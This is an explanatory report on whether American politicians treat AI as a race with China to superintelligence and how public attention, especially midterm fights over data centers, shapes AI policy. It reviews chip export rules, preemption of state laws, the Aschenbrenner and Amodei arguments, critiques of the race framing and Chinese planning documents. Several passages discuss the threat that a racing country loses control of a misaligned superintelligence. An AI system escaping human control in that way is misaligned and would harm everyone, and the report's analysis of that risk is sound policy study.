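# Do Politicians Treat AI as a Race to Superintelligence, and How Does Public Attention Change AI Policy?

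## Background: the two questions and who decides AI policy

American politicians of both parties have described artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China for about a decade. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did so at a hearing in fall 2016, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win this race. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke at a House hearing in January 2026 of an overwhelming consensus that America must lead. At another House hearing that month, Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, said he worried that members just kept repeating such language without much strategy behind it.

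Yet when candidates fought over AI in the November 2026 midterm elections, they fought over data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) hints at why. The magazine rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) in five areas. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security but far apart on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These ratings are one magazine's readings of votes and statements, and averages can hide disagreements within a party. Still, they suggest that the parties had little to fight about on national security. ABC News also noted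 that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters.

The contrast raises two questions. Will political leaders treat AI as inseparable from great-power competition, and so put beating China ahead of jobs, safety and electricity prices? And does rising public attention to AI change what governments do?

Public attention on this scale is new. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire called AI policy a "total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election. In *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*, Levy (2026) wrote that few people had heard of a data center two years earlier. Evidence about the effect of voters' attention therefore covers a short period and one round of national elections.

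### Terms

A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some responses look natural. Describing a data center as an asset in a contest with China makes delay look reckless, while describing it as a load on the local power grid raises the question of who pays for the new lines. Both descriptions can be true. Politicians can also use the same frame to argue for different policies. Roll Call found Republicans citing the race in favor of lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power, while Meeks cited it against the administration's decision to let some AI chips go to China.

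Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The strongest version of the race frame holds that the first power to build it gains lasting dominance. In the US, official use of the term has recently changed. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. The president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). An American official who speaks of "super intelligence" may now mean ordinary AI, such as a customer-service chatbot, so the phrase alone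 is poor evidence that the official expects machines to outthink people.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models in data centers, which need large amounts of electricity and often water. According to Levy, Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to invest more than $700 billion in American data centers in 2026.

Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Preemption means a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. MAGA Inc., the super PAC allied with Trump, spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ads in the 2026 campaign, according to Newsweek.

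### Who decides what

The president and federal agencies decide who may buy American chips, which is the AI policy decision most directly related to China. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress gave the president standing authority over exports with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses that authority day to day. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau announced controls aimed at China's semiconductor and advanced computing industries. *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China’s Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), from the law firm Winston & Strawn, described the controls as novel. Under such controls, a company that wants to ship a listed chip applies for a license, and the Bureau's review policy largely determines whether the company gets one.

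That policy can change fast. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, could sell its H200 chip to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) ranked the H200 as the company's second-best AI chip. The United States would take 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Officials had been reviewing license applications for the H200 and similar chips with a presumption of denial. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The change took one announcement and one agency rule, without a vote in Congress.

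The president also negotiates with Beijing. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the Treasury secretary's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At home, agencies choose which AI systems the government buys and on what terms, a power called procurement. The president can also issue executive orders, which are instructions to the executive branch.

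Executive orders are not statutes, and the president generally cannot override state laws by himself, as the legal research group LawAI explained in a commentary on a draft of Trump's order about state AI laws. The order he signed on December 11, 2025, works indirectly, by directing the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against state laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). It also uses federal funding to pressure states (The National Law Review, *The Politics of AI Regulation*, 2026). A state can fight the agencies' actions in court and replace lost federal funds with its own money.

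Congress can preempt state AI laws. Some Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on such laws as part of the budget package known as the Big Beautiful Bill, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Klapper and colleagues reported that attempts to attach a moratorium to must-pass legislation failed. Congress can also regulate AI itself, though under Republican control it declined to restrict the technology, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

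Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, giving them full control for the first time since 2023, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported. They take over in January 2027, but the president can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

That arithmetic makes a regulatory statute unlikely, but Congress has other options. Committees can summon AI executives to testify. Lawmakers can also attach a measure to a must-pass bill, so that the president can't block the measure without vetoing the whole bill. For example, on December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of the three would bar sales to China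 of Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) judged that the president might have no choice but to bargain.

States have acted on much of the AI policy that Congress has left unaddressed. By McGuire's count, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, including disclosure rules, safety testing requirements and bans on new data centers. Introduced bills may never become law, but several major state laws imposed safety and accountability duties on AI developers from January 1, 2026, according to Schmidt's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*.

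States also control much of what a data center needs. State commissions regulate most retail electricity rates, state agencies issue water permits, and legislatures grant tax breaks. For example, David Crowley, the Democrat elected governor of Wisconsin in November 2026, told the Associated Press that he was considering rules on disclosing water and energy use, requiring community support for each project, and protecting ratepayers. During the campaign, he had backed ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

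Local governments usually decide whether a data center can be built. County boards and city councils write zoning rules and approve or refuse projects, and some cities own the electric utility. Voters sometimes decide directly. Data centers featured in 41 ballot measures in 10 states in November 2026, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026).

### Why the race argument may weigh more in some places

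The argument fits chip exports best, because the buyer is Chinese, the officials in charge have national security as part of their job, and few voters would notice a change in license policy. Even here, two officials equally set on winning could disagree about whether to allow the sale of the same chip. Stephan Lang, a former American diplomat, told Roll Call that there are different theories of how to stay ahead. One is to stop China from developing the technology, and another is to get it to depend on American products.

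Members of Congress hear the argument alongside others. They sit on committees that deal with China, and they answer to constituents who pay power bills. Congress can act on both pressures, and both were visible within about a week of the midterms. Chuck Schumer, the Democrat whom colleagues expected to lead the new Senate majority, said one of his priorities was protecting people from data centers' energy costs. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, then said that Congress was developing a consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

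A county board member could accept every premise of the AI race and still vote against a data center. Governors conduct little foreign policy, and county boards conduct none. Any benefits of an American lead in AI would spread across the whole country, while the noise and new wells would stay in one county. Refusing one project also barely changes how much gets built nationally, because the developer can often build elsewhere.

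Trump's own appeals to local communities fit this reasoning. In August 2026 he said that as a mayor or governor he would want a large data center because "the jobs are enormous" and so are the taxes, according to Levy. In a post that month, quoted by Newsweek, he warned that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor". Both remarks appealed to local interests, but two remarks don't establish a pattern, and he may have invoked China elsewhere.

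If an argument is more persuasive in some places than others, moving a decision can change its outcome. This is much of why preemption matters, since it would move AI safety law from the states to the federal government, where the race argument has a larger audience. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that the race narrative is "used to unlock" preemption and other policies that need to be evaluated on their own merits.

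The same division of powers makes it harder to infer politicians' beliefs from their decisions. A governor who restricts data centers has not necessarily rejected the race with China, because voters gave the governor authority over data centers while someone else decides chip policy.

### Dates

| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China publishes a national plan for AI development | China's State Council |
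| October 7, 2022 | The United States announces broad controls on advanced chips for China | Commerce Department |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI launches the chatbot ChatGPT | Company |
| October 2023 | Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI safety | President |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and signs a replacement | President |
| July 2025 | The Senate strips the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill | Congress |
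| July 2025 | The administration publishes its AI Action Plan | White House |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | President |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | President |
| January 1, 2026 | Several major state AI laws take effect | States |
| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review replaces the presumption of denial for the H200 | Commerce Department |
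| March 20, 2026 | The administration releases a framework for federal AI legislation | White House |
| September 2026 | The United States and China agree on a channel for AI incidents | Both governments |
| September 29, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" becomes the US government's term for AI | President |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | Voters |
| November 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigns over a spy scandal and returns | Company |
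| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military AI decisions | Both presidents |
| December 3, 2026 | Chip-export bills clear the last hurdle to joining the defense bill | Congress |
| January 2027 | Democrats are due to take control of Congress | Congress |

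## What the race-to-superintelligence framing claims

Calling AI a race leaves open what the winner gets. It could be export sales, better weapons or lasting control over other countries. The race-to-superintelligence framing is about lasting control, and it rests on four premises:

1. Developers can build superintelligence soon.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
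3. The rival is trying to build it first.
4. Keeping the lead therefore outranks other goals.

A politician can accept some of these and reject others, and phrases about beating China fit almost any mixture.

The argument became prominent only in 2024, according to Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis. Before then, people who talked about an AI race often left it unclear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition. He attributes the change mostly to two essays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* that October.

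### Superintelligence soon

Amodei described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic said it expected transformative AI by 2028.

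The main reason to expect such speed is that AI can do AI research. Once it does most of that work, the pace of human researchers no longer limits progress, and each generation of systems helps to build the next. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but they think the use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this process. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates since then have put the date much sooner.

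Not everyone accepts this timetable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reports significant disagreement over whether AI could get this far in the near term. Mateusz considers it uncertain whether AI can soon improve itself in the way the race argument requires. Even after a breakthrough, new ideas would still have to go through testing, procurement and manufacturing. Amodei accepts much of this. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because cells grow at a fixed speed and hardware takes time to build. Superintelligence could therefore take years to shift the balance of power, even if it arrived on schedule.

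### A decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an advantage big enough to allow "complete world domination". Amadori and colleagues describe how believers think a country would gain one. The leading country automates AI research, so its small lead grows until nobody can catch up. It puts the same systems to work on weapons, cyberattacks and missile defenses. Eventually it can easily disable its rivals' forces, and it uses that power, or the threat of it, to shut down their AI programs.

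Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could make a war as lopsided as the 1991 Gulf War, because AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The Gulf War is his main evidence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but the coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

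If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, as Aschenbrenner suggests, a one-year lead is worth about ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would roughly match the Gulf War gap. He adds that if AI improves itself fast enough, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He also thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, by tracking submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and shooting down whatever remained.

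This premise looks weakest for nuclear weapons. The attacker has to find nearly every missile, because the defender needs only a few to survive. Rendall and colleagues report an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that countermeasures could defeat such an attack even if a superintelligence planned it. Mateusz argues more broadly that being much more powerful than an opponent is often not enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but by his account it still failed to get the governments it wanted.

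Defenders can answer, correctly, that nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent. That uncertainty is a reason neither to dismiss the premise nor to stake every other policy on it.

### A rival that is trying

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" China's leaders recognized the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most mental tasks. He did not claim that China was already racing, but he expected its leaders to reach that view as AI revenues and capabilities grew, and he thought America should plan on it. He thought China could then compete by building more and by stealing. It had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he considered American AI companies' security so poor that Chinese spies could take the key algorithms.

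Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could change that. *Against Aschenbrenner* likewise argues that Aschenbrenner's story helps create the danger it describes. This premise could therefore be false when a politician adopts it and become true because enough politicians did.

### The lead before everything else

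Aschenbrenner argues for putting staying ahead in the AI race first because losing it, unlike most policy mistakes, might be irreversible. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who could refuse orders. With obedient robots and AI surveillance, he argues, a dictator could rule without them and never lose power. If losing the race means that, higher power bills or some lost jobs seem minor by comparison.

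However, neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei concludes that governments should sacrifice safety for speed. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the leader can use some of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment to make sure its systems are under control. He thinks the leader might have that option with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. Amodei proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gets ahead by securing its chip supply and limiting its adversaries' access. It would use its military superiority as a threat and offer to share AI's benefits, until even its worst adversaries preferred to join. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 Amodei also called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models after third-party testing.

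Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came closer to stating the fourth premise plainly. While ordering the military to adopt AI, he said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

The deepest objection to the fourth premise is that the winner may not control what it builds. Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy runs against American security interests, whatever one's politics. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he called the race to superintelligence a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes.

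So the argument implicitly assumes that the first country to build superintelligence can control it. According to Amadori and colleagues, this belief separates people who expect one country to dominate from people who expect human extinction, though the two groups largely agree about how powerful AI will become. A third group expects AI to replace a lot of human work without giving anyone the means to overpower a rival. The race argument therefore depends on AI being both strong enough to defeat a nuclear power and controllable.

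### Other contests called a race

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China. Four are to reach AGI, to get AI into the military and intelligence agencies, to get it into the economy, and to supply the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they say both countries should avoid. They think America may have a narrow lead in the race to AGI but is in a far more precarious position in the rest. They also doubt that reaching the frontier first will decide the contest, because China's best models are only months behind and advanced models are becoming easier to obtain.

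The infrastructure race is the easiest to confuse with the race to superintelligence. White House AI czar David Sacks defined winning it as 80% of the world using the American "tech stack", meaning American chips, data centers, models and standards. People can want that without believing in superintelligence. The race resembles the competition to sell telephone networks or operating systems to other countries, in which the winners gain revenue and influence and the losers can try again.

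The policies differ too. Kahl and Mitre don't take a position on every point below, so some entries infer one from the goal.

| Goal | Chip sales | Safety rules | Cooperation with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build superintelligence first | Deny China advanced chips | Only those that don't cost the lead | Once the lead is safe, on the leader's terms |
| Supply the world's technology stack | Sell widely; advocates can disagree about China | Light, or designed to win customers' trust | Limited, since China is the competing supplier |
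| Adopt AI in the military | Deny chips that help a rival's forces | Test models for misuse and for military value | Limits on particular uses, such as nuclear launch |
| Adopt AI across the economy | Less important than adoption at home | Support for displaced workers | Little at stake |
| Avoid a race to the bottom | Depends on whether sales calm or sharpen the rivalry | Strong, with crisis exercises | Share safety methods and reports of incidents |

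The conflict is clearest in chip sales. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently, though the decision fits the goal of making China depend on American products. A politician can also pursue several goals at once, as Anthropic does. The company wants tight chip controls on China and more exports of American AI to other countries, although it ranks having the most capable models above adoption and distribution. It sells those models, so it would gain commercially from both policies.

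### What a 12-month lead is worth

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China in building superintelligence. How much that lead matters depends on how quickly it becomes decisive and how easily China can copy the technology.

**If the advantage is decisive almost at once,** a 12-month lead is very long. If the leader needs two months to turn its new system into overwhelming power, it could spend six months on safety checks first and still finish four months before its rival had a superintelligence. With a two-month lead, it would have no time for those checks. Aschenbrenner has this case in mind when he talks about using part of a lead for safety.

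This calculation holds only if the leader knows how far ahead it is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A government that thinks its lead could be anything from two months to 20 may not dare to pause. A rival that can see it is about to lose also has its strongest reason to attack during those 12 months.

**If the advantage builds steadily over ten years,** the same lead matters much less. The follower is always where the leader was a year earlier, so after five years the leader has 50% of the eventual advantage and the follower has 40%. When the leader has all of it, the follower has 90%. That gap could still decide a badly timed war, but it wouldn't let the leader dominate the world.

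Growth may not be steady, since AI that improves AI should speed progress up. But even exponential growth is not enough for the leader to pull away. If capability doubles every year, a leader with a 12-month lead is twice as capable as the follower in the first year and still twice as capable in the tenth. The ratio increases only if the doublings come faster. When capability doubles every six months, the same lead makes the leader four times as capable, and when it doubles every three months, 16 times. The leader can also pull away by slowing the follower down, which is the purpose of chip controls.

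**If the follower can copy each result in six months,** the lead shrinks to six months no matter how fast the leader advances. With the two-month conversion time from the first case, that would still be enough to win, but it would leave no time for the six-month safety pause. In the ten-year case, the lead would shrink to a twentieth of the ten years. Copying therefore weakens the race argument most if superintelligence changes the world slowly. If the change is quick, copying mainly removes the time available for caution.

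Dan Wang, a writer on the Chinese economy quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects this kind of close pursuit. America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and he sees no obvious reason why it would keep one on superintelligence unless the advantage is "decisive immediately".

Defenders answer that policy can change how long copying takes. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead. It argued that the United States could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, blocking Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centers, and curbing distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. The leader could also keep its best system secret, but would then give up the revenue from selling it.

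### Whether AI is a race at all

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the idea that AI is a race. They argue first that AI has no finish line, whereas the space race had one in the first Moon landing. A country that pulls ahead in AI has to keep advancing to stay ahead. To win permanently, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's capacity for research or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson say that politicians who want that should admit it.

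History gives some reason to doubt that the United States would attack rivals to protect a lead in AI. As Mateusz notes, it did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s to protect its advantage. If it would not use a lead in AI either, it is hard to see how that lead would become permanent. Amodei's incentives for joining a coalition are meant to solve this problem, since a coalition that is attractive enough to join never has to attack, but they work only while the holdouts can't catch up on their own.

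Anthropic's 2026 paper concedes that the word "race" gives a false impression of conclusive victory, and describes an ongoing contest over who sets the rules for AI. This is a weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's, because a lead in such a contest can be valuable without mattering more than everything else.

Arbel and Tokson's second argument is that knowledge leaks, so an advance by the leader often helps its followers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods secret. But the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for printing the finest circuits on chips. Those leads depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy, whereas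 AI ideas spread through papers, products and departing staff.

Arbel and Tokson's lithography example may help their opponents more than it helps them. Chinese chipmakers lack these machines, which is one reason they struggle to make advanced AI chips in quantity. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce just 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If progress in AI depends mainly on chips, an American lead in AI could last as long as the lead in chipmaking. Arbel and Tokson respond that o1 shifted the contest toward better algorithms, where Chinese companies can innovate. But Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms also takes huge numbers of experiments, which require chips.

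They also question how much the winner would gain economically. Customers switch easily between AI models, and many care more about price or speed than about having the smartest one. They say the strongest argument for a lasting lead is that AI could keep improving itself. But they doubt such a lead would last, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and the eventual limits may be hardware and electricity, and China does well on electricity.

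In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposed a simpler test, which is to ask who won the race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors and companies got rich, but every developed country ended up with all three and the balance of power barely changed. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, whereas a country without the best stealth bomber just has slightly worse planes. Alexander thinks AI is like the bomber unless it improves itself so fast that one side is suddenly centuries ahead. In that case there would be no time to correct a system's mistakes between one level of ability and the next, so alignment would matter more than who came first. He considers it inconsistent to dismiss alignment as science fiction and still insist on winning.

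This is a good test for politicians because it exposes a common inconsistency. It's less conclusive against Aschenbrenner, whose Gulf War example falls between the two cases. The Iraqi army had older tanks and planes, and it still lost almost everything. If AI compressed decades of weapons development into a few years, a short delay could leave a country hopelessly behind militarily, even without an overnight leap. The leader would also have some time to correct its systems along the way, though perhaps not enough.

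Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might bring a decisive advantage but argue that racing for it is still not worth the risk. They see three dangers. The United States could lose the race. Racing could start a war, because automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis and because a country that fears falling permanently behind may strike first. Whoever finishes first could also lose control of the system, because safety work takes time and each side would be tempted to skip it.

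They then question what Aschenbrenner expects America to do after it wins. His plan assumes that China would not start a preventive war, that America could later pressure China into a safety agreement or disarm it with acceptable losses, and that an American government would care about safety once it had won. A monopoly on superintelligence could also lead to a dictatorship in America.

Aschenbrenner had already expected desperate attempts at sabotage, and wanted to head them off by offering China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. He considered an early treaty even less realistic, since either side could win everything by secretly breaking it. Rendall and colleagues also weaken their own case on war by doubting that leaders would attack a nuclear power over something many leaders regard as science fiction. But they think a visible burst of AI self-improvement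 could change that.

On the third risk, the two camps agree that a close race makes everyone less careful. Defenders conclude that America should get far enough ahead to slow down safely. Critics expect that trying to do so would make China speed up, which would keep the race close. Rendall and colleagues would rather share solutions to alignment, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will be most productive when America has a large lead.

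## Whether China and other governments see the same race

Chinese planning documents are good evidence of whether China is trying to build superintelligence first, because officials act on them. A participant in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that Beijing usually ties the priorities in a five-year plan to the criteria for promoting officials. A goal in such a plan is therefore stronger evidence than a line in a speech.

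### What the Chinese plans contain

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan also had domestic aims, including "creating a safer, more comfortable and convenient society" (quoted in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, 2018).

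Later documents focus on practical uses. The Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a translated title in which President Xi Jinping urges China to "be strongly oriented toward applications". Four months later, the State Council issued *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI+. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, in fields from crop breeding to elder care. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in AI+. The closest the document comes is supporting several technical approaches to AI and faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters.

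The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature passed in March 2026, mentions general AI in one phrase. In Euclera's English translation, China will encourage innovation in AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The plan sets no target, date or budget for this work, though it does include a target of about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and name the railway lines the government will build. For very large computing clusters, the government promises only feasibility studies.

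Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* reads the plan's word "exploring" as a hedge. Beijing may doubt that making current models bigger is the only route to general AI, or may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that the plan focuses on getting AI into use across the economy.

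China still wants to lead in AI. The plan includes "extraordinary measures" to help make the country a global leader in AI and quantum technology, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). It also prioritizes "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems, as the defense publisher Janes reports. But these goals belong to the races for adoption and military strength, which Kahl and Mitre separate from the race to AGI, and a country can pursue them without expecting AI to surpass human intelligence.

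### One term, two translations

Translators often render the plan's term 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence", but Transformer argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a more direct translation. The difference matters because a general-purpose system need only be useful for many jobs, as today's chatbots are. The plan's next sentence is about developing "general-purpose" language models alongside models for particular industries, so there the term clearly refers to breadth of use.

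Analysts also disagree about how new the phrase is. Trivium China calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replies that the term has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The phrase could still be new to five-year plans, since the 2017 document wasn't one. But if the commenter is right, the phrase is weak evidence that Beijing adopted a new goal in 2026.

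Chinese officials' comparisons suggest that they use the term in its broader sense. China's top economic planning body, writing in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries gained from those technologies mainly by using them widely. But it isn't possible to tell from the translation alone what every Chinese speaker means, and some Chinese scientists plainly use the term for a machine with humanlike abilities.

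### Company ambitions and computing power

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the state's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, according to Transformer. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and they count Alibaba among those aiming for superintelligence.

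China spends less on AI than the United States does. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because Alibaba is far richer than Zhipu and the Chinese state can add money. Amadori and colleagues point to an investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI and robotics. That is still only about a fifth of the $700 billion that five American companies expected to invest in American data centers in 2026.

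Chinese companies also have fewer advanced chips. American export controls restricted their access to the best ones in October 2022. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which would be too little to make up the shortfall. Chinese companies fill part of the gap by renting computing power in foreign data centers.

Beijing could partly compensate by pooling the chips China has, but Transformer found no concerted government effort to centralize the country's computing power. A state-led project to build AGI by the American method of training ever larger models would need such centralization.

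### The argument that the race is an American construction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes that the supposed race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is largely fictional. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks there is a real race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

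Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in an essay for The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. These advisers saw current methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. The essay said China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it at all. The leaders wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American crash program that built the first atomic bomb.

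Chinese openness supports their argument. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release models that anyone can download, and the State Council's AI+ document describes AI as an "international public good". A government that expected AI to bring world domination would hardly encourage companies to give it away. Rendall and colleagues also note that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But releasing free models also helps companies that are behind win users, and Beijing could tell them to stop if they took the lead. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that China has already warned AI leaders against traveling to the United States, partly because it feared they would reveal confidential information.

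Others have reached similar conclusions about the rivalry as a whole. A literature review by He and Heeks, *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, found that the "cold war" framing comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts America's focus on AGI with China's several contests. Transformer quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings listing these as efficiency, adoption and physical integration. The Transformer article draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it doesn't independently support his view.

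### Reasons to doubt that China is not racing

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He calls AGI a top priority in the Party's increasingly centralized technology planning. By his account, Xi used a 2018 Politburo session to put the 2017 AI plan into effect and to define frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power. In 2020, the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

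CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also argues that China is pursuing both adoption and AGI, and that it is doing so through a wider range of approaches than the United States. Besides large language models, the Chinese state supports brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. If they are right, putting robots in factories is also AGI research, so adoption and the race to AGI partly overlap.

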